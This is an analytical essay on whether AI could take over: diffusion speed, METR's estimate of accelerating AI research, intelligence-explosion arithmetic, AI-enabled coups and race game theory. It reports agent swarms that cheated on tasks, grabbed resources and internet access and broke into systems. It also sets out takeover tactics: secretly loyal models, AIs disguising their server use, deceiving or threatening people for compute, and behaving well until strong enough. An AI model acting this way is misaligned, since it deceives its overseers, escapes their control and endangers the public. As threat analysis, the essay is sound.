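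Narayanan and Kapoor think that developing products will often be slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar feedback because their mistakes can kill people. Much of an organization's knowledge is also in its employees' heads, so developers may have to learn each industry's work separately, and sometimes each company's.

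The essay's most important premise is that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. That would give society time to adapt, however fast developers improve AI methods. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also don't argue that slow institutions would restrain a superintelligence, because they consider the concept, as usually understood, incoherent. In their view, AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Critics who cite the essay to show that hospitals and ministries would hold back a real superintelligence are claiming more than it argues.

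### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Scott Alexander and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which machines take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute six of the essay's theses, starting with slow diffusion. They take Narayanan and Kapoor to be saying that safety worries may make people unwilling to use AI for decades.

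Individual doctors have adopted AI quickly. In an American Medical Association survey, 66 percent said they used some kind of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Much of this use was for paperwork, and a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking a hospital committee. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence covers official prediction tools, not this informal use, but it does show that hospitals are much slower to let a machine make decisions.

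A more capable AI might also be easier to adopt than a less capable one. A firm doesn't have to redesign its offices before it hires an accountant, because the accountant learns how the firm works. If an AI could learn this too, firms might adopt it about as quickly as they hire people, and the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how long adoption takes. Current models can't learn this well. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, predicts superintelligence by 2030 but accepts that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

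Even an AI that learned a job by doing it would need the authority to do it. A hospital can hire a surgeon within months because medical schools, licensing boards and courts have already decided what surgeons may do and who pays when an operation goes wrong. Few countries have decided these things for a machine that performs surgery on its own.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI 2027 team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that it would stop being one if developers soon built and deployed an AI with the full range of human abilities. They agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They also agreed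 that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

Given the statement, the two camps disagree mainly about when such an AI will arrive. AI Futures forecasts that a profound jump in AI's abilities will begin within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. Neither camp expects slow institutions to keep the world normal if the jump comes soon.

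### A drug, an assistant and a balance sheet

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how long testing and approval can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug and says it went from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months. On September 9, 2026, the company announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

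Institutions cause only part of this delay. Trials of drugs for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, because lung damage builds up slowly, and doctors also have to find enough patients. Regulators usually take about another year to review a finished application. A superintelligence might design a drug so effective that a small, short trial could show that it works. The superintelligence might even predict the result without a trial, but then a regulator would have to trust the prediction, and so far regulators have good reason not to.

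Adoption can be very fast when one person can decide alone. In October 2026, CNA reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's AI agent, within a month and a half. That is roughly 3 percent of the two countries' population. But opening an account takes little effort, and Meta could advertise Muse to users of its other apps. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how many hours people spend with Muse and what they let it do.

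Revenue is a better measure of serious use than the number of accounts. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Electric power grew far more slowly in its early decades.

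The effect on most people's lives has been smaller. Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion earlier in 2026 that most people use AI every day but still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. Employment had not changed significantly, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Revenue can grow very fast from a small base without changing much of an economy, and both sides should expect this in the early years of an important technology.

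The number of people who have to agree explains part of the difference between Muse and rentosertib, but it can't explain all of it. Even if everyone agreed, they would still have to wait to see what happened to the patients' lungs.

### Research that needs little outside agreement

An AI company using its own models for research doesn't have to recruit patients, win votes or get a drug regulator's approval, and its managers can put a new model to work the day it is ready. It still needs chips, electricity and investors. But because institutions slow AI research less than they slow other work, AI's abilities could rise quickly while hospitals and ministries change slowly.

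METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for signs of this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power.

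The published estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, depends on the method:

| Measurement | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
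| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI's own help now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

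Outsiders can't fully check the finding that AI development has accelerated substantially, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it access and free use of their models. The finding surprised people who were already worried about AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

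Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Developers improve models by using more computing power for training and by finding algorithms that get more out of it. These gains multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms, which means finding improvements three times as fast.

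Better algorithms require both researchers' work and expensive chips to test their ideas. If work and chips matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times the work. Cotra, who tries a range of assumptions and allows for good ideas getting harder to find, suggests that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Employees informally estimate about twelvefold.

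Cotra's calculation assumes that work can replace chips fairly well. In the two-input formula with r = −1, even unlimited intelligence only doubles the result, so AI help alone could never have tripled the pace of discovery. If her tenfold figure is roughly right, AI research is less of a weak-link process than that example. She also doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Large teams spend much of their time keeping each other informed. AI that makes each researcher faster avoids some of that communication, and so partly replaces coordination.

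Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that hasty companies do worse in the market. In their example, Waymo developed self-driving cars cautiously and now leads the industry, while two less careful rivals, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, failed. But a self-driving car that hits someone makes the news the same day. If an AI company relies on a research agent that quietly makes the next model less trustworthy, the company may not find out for months, and its customers may never know.

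Anthropic set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at the point where AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

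### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The pace of progress can double without causing an intelligence explosion. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes three forecasts that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. METR's findings support the first forecast, but superintelligence follows quickly only if each improvement in AI makes the next one easy enough.

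Suppose people double AI's ability once, and the better AI then speeds up research enough to add a further k doublings. Those add k² more, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − k) doublings:

| k | Total doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified version, that puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help adds little to what people would have achieved anyway. A small error in k would barely affect the forecast in that range, but would change it completely if k were near 1. Naam wants better data and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

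The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also expect diminishing returns. Smith (2026) explains in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that they find AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it requires more resources than the last. They conclude from a model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

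Naam argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November report weakens this argument considerably, though the lower estimate of 1.4 times for all developers leaves some doubt. The argument from diminishing returns survives. Cotra accepts that ideas get harder to find, but thinks the amount of AI work could grow fast enough to more than make up for it. She calculates that extending the acceleration forward gives superintelligence within a year, but calls this extrapolation "naive".

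In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI will soon improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from useless to superhuman within a few years. In both fields, a program can check many of the answers, and a persistent worker who connects ideas from neighboring subjects can find a lot that others have missed.

Tests of current models support this for some parts of research more than others. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that on tasks that mostly involve software, this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable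 answers.

METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said this didn't surprise him. If choosing good research directions depends on similar judgment, people's judgment could become the bottleneck as machines take over everything else. That would slow the feedback loop only until the models' judgment improved.

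### Practice in the real world

Even a fully automated laboratory might need the outside world for data as well as money. Reed argues that a system can't get good at most things without practicing them, and that an AI company doesn't have the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains millions of finished programs, but for running a company or an election campaign, it mostly contains people's descriptions of how to do it rather than records of people doing it.

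What voters and customers want may become clear only when somebody offers them something. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help if the data on what they want don't exist yet. Simulations might not help either, because a laboratory can't tell whether its simulated customers behave like real ones. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at tests but could still be useless at politics.

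If Reed is right, slow institutions limit how capable AI becomes, as well as how soon people benefit from it. A hospital that refuses to share its records delays both. This gives the critics a stronger position than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which allows AI's abilities to advance much faster than its use. Reed's view also fits METR's finding that models do best where a program can check the answer.

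However, AIs could get this practice without slow institutions. If ten million people used an AI agent and let its developer learn from their use, the developer could gain a great deal of experience of shopping, planning and negotiation without needing government approval. Reed himself suggests that AI companies may take over one industry after another to get the experience they need. An AI also wouldn't have to be good at everything to do serious damage, since breaking into computers is among the easiest skills to practice inside a data center.

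### When ability outruns use

Suppose a hospital takes five years to approve and install a new system. The hospital is always five years behind the best available AI. If the pace of progress doubles, those five years contain as much improvement as ten did before. The gap between what the AI's developer can do and what the hospital can do therefore doubles, while the hospital's delay does nothing to slow the best AI.

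Competition can shorten the delay in adopting new technology in some places. A new factory could be laid out for electric motors while its older rivals were still deciding whether to rebuild, and a new company built around AI agents could take customers from firms that are slow to use them. A city's water authority and courts rarely face new competitors, so the parts of society that most need agreement may also remain the slowest to change.

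Smith now doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right debate for people worried about safety. When he introduced Naam's essay in September, he had already written that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happened in 2027. But the thirteen years between those dates would make a large difference to slow institutions, because a government could use them to train inspectors, rewrite its liability laws and replace old computer systems, which it could hardly do in one year.

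Slow institutions can adapt in time only if they adapt faster than the threat grows. A hospital that needs five years to adopt a diagnostic program may need as long to improve its defenses against hackers, who can start using a new model the day it comes out. Armed forces can be as slow as any civilian ministry in peacetime, but a commander who fears losing a war can order thousands of people to use a new weapon without their agreement.

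## Whether an AI takeover would need human cooperation

A commander's order achieves nothing if the soldiers ignore it. Critics who think that power comes from getting other people to go along can turn this into an argument that AI could never take over:

1. Changing the world on a large scale takes the cooperation of many people.
2. Intelligence alone can't secure that cooperation.
3. Therefore a superintelligence could not take over the world, however intelligent it was.

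Few people state the inference this bluntly. Fukuyama's water example relies on something like the two premises, but neither he nor Patel, who traces power to authority and trust, draws the conclusion. The inference still matters because people need something like it to get from doubting AI's promise to doubting its danger.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a superintelligence would have more than intelligence. It would have computers, probably money, and access to whatever systems its owners had connected it to. Many people of ordinary intelligence have gotten others to cooperate by paying or threatening them. So a critic also has to show that the machine couldn't use its other resources to get enough help, and that depends at least as much on bank accounts, passwords and weapons as on intelligence.

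"Cooperation" is also ambiguous. Power station staff cooperate with everyone who uses their electricity, in the sense that they supply it, but they haven't agreed to what those people do with it. A takeover might need many people to cooperate in this weak sense but very few to agree to it.

### Building and destroying

Suppose a city needs 20 groups to agree before it can build a water system, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 12 percent. Now suppose the city has built the system and someone wants to cut off the water. The system has 20 weak points, and a successful attack on any one would cut off the water. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of succeeding at one or more is about 88 percent.

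The premise that large effects take many people's cooperation is therefore much more plausible for building than for destroying.

However, the example overstates the attacker's chances. Engineers try to design important systems so that no single failure stops them. If the attacker had to get through three independent layers of protection, with a 10 percent chance of getting through each, the overall chance of success would be one in a thousand. People also repair damage, so an attack might cut off a city's water for a week and cause serious harm without giving the attacker control of the city.

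Coercing people takes more cooperation than destroying things but less than building them. A robber with a gun can empty a bank even though everyone inside objects. A ruler who wants to coerce a whole country for years needs police, jailers and informers, and has to keep them loyal.

### If destruction is easy, who needs a superintelligence?

If great harm takes so little cooperation, people may be able to do it without a superintelligence. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues this in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He writes that an intelligence with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, so the danger lies in what it is connected to, such as weapons, laboratories and computer networks. Stalin was not superintelligent, and he could not have had a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 without controlling the Soviet security apparatus.

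Sotos reasons that some people can already end civilization, so a superintelligence would only add one more name to the list. Let N be the number of people or machines with that ability, acting independently, and let P be the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. Civilization's median lifetime in years is then

ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 specialists and a P of one in a million, the median lifetime is 231 years, and a superintelligence with the same P would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 specialists, the median lifetime is 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

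These results depend almost entirely on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos considers one with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year, which makes it as dangerous as about 50,000 specialists. He answers that 50,000 specialists with this ability are a nearer and likelier prospect than murderous software. But if the machine appears while there are only 3,000 of them, his formula gives a very different picture:

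| Superintelligence's yearly chance of ending civilization | Median lifetime of civilization |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 231 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 231 years, less 28 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 224 years |
| 1 in 20 | 13 years |

MIRI's researchers would choose the last row or something worse. The formula therefore can't show anyone that superintelligence is unimportant unless they already think it is fairly safe. Sotos makes a stronger point that AI can't add more risk than the chance that civilization would otherwise survive. If humans already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilization within 20 years, the worst possible AI could add only one percentage point.

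His practical advice is good whatever the value of P. Better safeguards on weapons, laboratories and networks protect against malicious people as well as machines, so they are useful even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. They might also work against a superintelligence. A machine could become superintelligent in minutes and devise a perfect plan, but people would have time to interfere if the plan needed physical things that didn't exist yet.

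Someone who thinks large effects need wide cooperation can't easily cite Sotos for support. If a few thousand specialists could each end civilization, that premise is false. It is hard to see how a critic could be right both that people should worry about human attackers first and that nobody can do anything big without many others' cooperation.

Sotos also remarks that intellect isn't everything, since small-brained snakes kill about a hundred thousand people a year. But snakes don't control people, which points to a gap in his argument. A takeover is lasting control, and the ability to kill many people doesn't provide it.

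### Control without consent

In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin, the elected German government fled, and a nationalist official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Unions called a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off the city's electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days.

Armies far stronger than Kapp's have had similar trouble. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul twenty years later. Running a country against the wishes of its people is slow, expensive and often impossible, even when defeating its government is quick. The critics' first premise fits cases like these much better than it fits sabotage.

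But Kapp needed Germans to run the trains, and the Americans wanted a working Afghan state. A conqueror who needed no workers, taxes or recruits would only have to keep people from interfering. So the question is whether an AI, or a person using one, could do without the kind of people who stopped Kapp.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let one person or a small group stage a coup with hardly any human supporters. It notes that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", because they need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do all of their jobs, a strike like the one in Berlin would achieve little.

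A leader could get such a workforce openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The robots are told to follow the law and to obey the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations they would carry out illegal orders.

The head of an AI company might also tell its AI staff to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys and tests without finding anything wrong. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade people and hack other people's systems.

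AI would also make plots easier to hide. If a coup needs 100 people and each has a 2 percent chance of warning someone, the chance that nobody does is about 13 percent. If AI systems that never warn anyone do the work of 90 of those people, that chance rises to 82 percent.

But AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers decide separately, and a plotter may find enough of them who are greedy or frightened, whereas copies of one AI will mostly decide alike. If its developers have trained it well to refuse illegal orders, the whole force will refuse, but if they have trained it badly or someone has tampered with it, perhaps none of it will. So it makes sense for armies to buy AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends. It also recommends independent checks for secret loyalties, wider access to powerful models, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a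 coup. It thinks these and other measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now.

Building the robot army would itself take a great deal of cooperation, as a defender of the sceptical inference can point out. Legislators have to pay for it, generals have to order it, and engineers have to install it. But they would be cooperating to save money, protect soldiers' lives or keep up with a rival, not agreeing to a coup. The shopkeepers in Fukuyama's city resist the new pipes because they can see what they would lose. Each step toward an automated army, however, may look reasonable, and the danger appears only once machines have replaced enough people.

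All this describes a person taking power with AI's help, not AI taking power for itself. But a ruler who has replaced every human guard with AI must rely on AI to monitor AI. Forethought thinks that if the AI secretly had goals of its own, the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power from the ruler. The human plotter would have done the political work that critics think a machine can't do. An obviously disloyal AI would be less dangerous in this respect, because hardly anyone would choose it for a coup.

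### A population of AIs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to show that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He assumes that each AI is about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer. He asks only whether such AIs could defeat humanity, not why they would attack.

Karnofsky's argument depends on how many AIs there could be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more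 computers, so there might soon be billions of them.

Critics say that power comes from many people working together. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs get the benefits of a large organization without recruiting people, because there are already many AIs that can work together.

AIs attempting a takeover would need somewhere to run, and people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way around this. They might get people to rent property and computers for them through payment, deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. Or they might run on a company's servers while making those servers appear busy with the company's own work.

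Karnofsky's scenario also involves human cooperation, but the AI can choose whom to ask for help. A city building a water system has to work with the residents it has, and almost any group of them can delay the project. If only one adult in ten thousand would rent out a warehouse for good money without asking questions, a city with a million adults would still contain a hundred such people. The AI would have to choose carefully because some of the people it approached might call the police, though its helpers might never know they were working for an AI.

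Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between the AIs of different companies and governments won't protect people if those AIs have goals unlike ours and are willing to join forces, though many people assume it will. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. He expects warning signs, but points out that revolutions have those too, and that people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

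### Whether AIs would trust one another

Karnofsky simply assumes that "for some weird reason" the AIs people build will work together against humans. A critic of the takeover argument should challenge this assumption, because if AIs conflict with one another as people do, a billion of them may be no more united than humanity is.

Some people who fear AI agree with the critics that humans owe their power more to coordination than to individual brains, and find this alarming. AIs might be able to read one another's code, share information far faster than people can talk, and learn directly from one another's experience. A health service with ten thousand doctors may need years of meetings to change how it treats an illness, but a single update could change ten thousand copies of one AI doing the same job. On this view, AIs only a little cleverer than people could take over, because coordination,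 which people find hard, would be easy for them.

AIs may not find it easy to establish trust by showing each other their code. An AI could show a rival harmless code while running something else. Even the code it actually runs would reveal little, because a neural network consists largely of billions of numbers, and people can interpret only some of what those numbers do. AIs might interpret them better, but nobody knows how much better. Current training methods also don't automatically produce models that can share their thoughts directly, so someone would have to build that ability.

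Copies of one AI may not share the same goals. They would agree if each wanted a certain forest to survive, but if each wanted itself to survive, they would conflict whenever only some of them could. Whether copies would cooperate therefore depends on what training has taught them to care about, which developers can't yet control reliably.

AIs with different goals would also be tempted to betray one another. For example, three AIs might consider attempting a takeover together. They think it has a 60 percent chance of success, and each expects a third of the control. If total control is worth 100 to each of them and failure is worth nothing, taking part is worth 20. An AI would do better to report the plot if people could reliably promise it something worth more than 20.

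The AI would have to believe the promise, though, and people who can retrain or delete it whenever they like would struggle to make a credible one. Fearon describes the same commitment problem between states. The plotters face it too, since nothing would stop the strongest of the three from taking everything after they won. The most dangerous case is therefore a large population of AIs that want the same outcome and don't mind which of them brings it about.

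Laboratory games have given mixed results on how well AI agents cooperate, but evidence from outside the laboratory came in the summer of 2026. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, traces OpenAI's trouble back to May, when agents began getting loose inside the company. It repeats Patel's description of swarms that worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The agents argued, pressured one another and chose leaders, and some made sacrifices for others.

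Nguyen (2026), who heads the Boston Global Forum, gives a calmer account. The immediate causes seem to have been mistakes in setting up and containing the agents, which had an objective and access to tools but did not intend to rebel. Nguyen still thinks the most important fact is that the agents' power crossed a boundary before the people in charge realized it.

Both accounts can be true. The agents entered systems without the owners' consent, so the incidents are direct evidence that AI can do some kinds of harm without persuading anyone. They also show that agents can organize themselves without being told to. But Patel describes one swarm after another forming and being wiped out, so apparently none had found the kind of base Karnofsky imagines, where they would be safe from shutdown. And all the swarms Patel describes were at OpenAI, so we can learn little from them about whether rival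 companies' AIs would trust one another.

### Power stations and chip factories

AIs that cooperated fully with one another would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. For now, people run the power stations, mine the copper and drive the trucks. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI that wrecked this network would have to run on its existing chips until they wore out.

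This is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly take over soon. An AI clever enough to overpower humanity would presumably notice that it couldn't survive afterwards. An AI with no interest in surviving might do terrible damage, but it could not keep control.

Dependence on people is weaker protection against an AI that can wait. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while their numbers grow, just as rebels hold off attacking until they see a real chance of winning. The Berlin strike worked because everybody knew that Kapp had seized power and the unions could tell their members to stop work. Workers who didn't suspect the AIs would have no reason to strike, and would keep supplying electricity to any customer who paid.

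Companies may also end AI's dependence on human workers on their own, to cut costs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots will need a lot of technical progress before they can do every job, but at that price a power company would need little encouragement from an AI to replace its staff. People would then lose the ability to resist an AI by refusing to do that work.

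Automation would only gradually remove people's power to stop an AI by refusing to work. Automating a warehouse is much easier than automating the repair of a chip-printing machine. For some time, a few thousand technicians might be able to stop a hostile AI by staying home, if someone told them to in time.

### Authority that people give away

An AI would not have to seize authority that people had already given it. The psychologist Steven Pinker mocked this idea in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that the fear of AI assumed people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He still distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). His earlier criticism holds against the idea that people would put a machine in charge of everything at once, but they usually hand over authority one task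 at a time.

Fukuyama told Walker in an interview that people would probably give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions, but also that nobody would want to give up power to them. Both can be true if people resist handing over power as a whole but give it away in pieces, each in return for something useful. For example, a general who would never agree to obey a computer might let one fire at incoming missiles, because no human could react in time. A commenter on Fukuyama's essay in Persuasion expected presidents to do the same, since none of them could gather a cabinet before a hypersonic missile arrived.

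The essay compares AI agents to the staff of any large organization. A boss who decides everything gets little done, but delegating may mean losing control of what the staff do. Fukuyama, who studies bureaucracy, wrote that there was "no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control". This is an old problem in his field. It could be harder with AI, because a boss has some idea why a human employee might misbehave and can threaten to fire them.

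Jerry Kaplan, a critic of AI hype, replied on the same page that calling AI an existential threat was "a wild exaggeration". He wrote that AI systems don't want anything, and that someone who set out to destroy humanity with one would probably not get far anytime soon. He thought only a fool would let an agent sign contracts or make financial commitments at its own discretion, and that organizations would need 10 to 20 years to use the technology productively.

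Little more than a year later, companies were selling agents that shop with their customers' money. Kaplan may still be right that using them is foolish, but millions of people were soon willing to try. His other main point has held up better. Defenders can use AI to detect and stop attacks, so the attacker doesn't automatically have the advantage.

The premise that intelligence can't secure cooperation matters less when people delegate tasks to AI. People give an agent that books flights well access to a credit card, even if it has no political skill. They could still take back most of what they have delegated so far. That would become harder if they forgot how to do the work themselves, or if a country that switched off its military AI would be defenseless against one that hadn't. People might also lose influence gradually without any AI attempting a takeover.

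### Is Fukuyama consistent?

In his June 2025 essay *Delegation and Destruction*, Fukuyama called the dangers of AI real. He worried that fake videos and cyberattacks would weaken trust in institutions and deepen political divisions. Four months later he wrote that a superintelligence could not get a water system built. In September 2026 he still rejected forecasts of explosive growth, citing material and political limits, but he was more open to some catastrophic scenarios and favored a negotiated slowdown of AI development.

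Doubting that AI could cause explosive growth is mostly consistent with believing that it could cause a catastrophe. Explosive growth would require people all over the world to change what they build, buy and permit, while a catastrophe might require only a few failures. Someone can believe that an AI could not give Dhaka a good water supply but could cut off the supply it has. Similarly, a government needs its citizens' help to build trust, but a liar does not need their help to destroy it with fake videos.

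The material limits he describes are harder to reconcile with the more extreme scenarios. If physical products need slow trial and error, as he argues, so would the robots and factories that an AI designed for itself. An AI that no longer needed people would have to run mines, power stations and chip plants, which amounts to a second economy. Karnofsky thinks AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. Anyone who thinks the economy can't grow explosively should doubt that such an economy could emerge quickly.

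Fukuyama can therefore consistently fear a takeover that takes decades, or AI that misuses existing things such as computer networks, weapons and the authority people have delegated to it. He has much less reason to fear that AI will build itself an independent industrial base within a few years. MIRI holds roughly the opposite view, that a superintelligence would soon invent ways around such limits.

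The negotiated slowdown would need rival companies and governments to make an agreement and keep it, which Fukuyama thinks people are bad at even when the subject is water pipes. He can consistently recommend something difficult, but his own argument gives him reason to expect resistance. Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slower pace in 2026, and the Trump administration refused. Hendrix quotes the president's reason: "whoever wins AI, wins". In five national polls that year, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

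## Restraining AI as a coordination problem

The coordination thesis can raise concern about superintelligence as well as lower it. If people are as bad at acting together as the critics say, a dangerous AI that needed many people's cooperation would have trouble getting it. But people would also struggle with the joint action needed to develop AI safely, which is alarming if stopping someone from building a dangerous AI requires many people to cooperate.

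### Two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets 5. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. But any racing, by one developer or both, brings a catastrophe with probability p, and then each ends up with −20 instead. A lone racer can therefore expect 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. Developer A's payoff comes first:

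| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −20p, 10 − 30p |
| A races | 10 − 30p, −20p | 5 − 25p, 5 − 25p |

If one developer pauses, the other does better by racing only if 10 − 30p is more than 5, so p must be below 1/6, or about 17 percent. Below that level, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice facing the fish farmers. Above 1/6, a developer that expects the other to pause should pause too, so mutual pausing is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, which makes this an assurance problem, like getting everyone to leave Craigslist.

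| What a developer can expect | If p is 10% | If p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 7 | 1 |
| It pauses alone | −2 | −6 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Even when mutual pausing is stable, pausing is the better choice for each developer only if the chance that the other will pause is above (1 − p)/(5p), where p is the risk. This threshold is 80 percent at a risk of 20 percent, about 47 percent at a risk of 30 percent, and 20 percent at a risk of 50 percent.

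The developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts it at 10 percent and B at 30 percent. A will race whatever B does. Knowing this, B expects −6 from pausing and −2.5 from racing, so it races too, although it expects the race to leave it worse off. Two developers who trust each other completely can therefore fail to agree because they disagree about the risk.

More knowledge could produce more coordination here. If research convinced both developers that the risk was 30 percent, a stable pause would become possible even if neither became more trusting or public-spirited. Research that convinced them the risk was 10 percent would make one impossible. But both would have to believe the research, and a developer that wants to race has a motive to doubt it.

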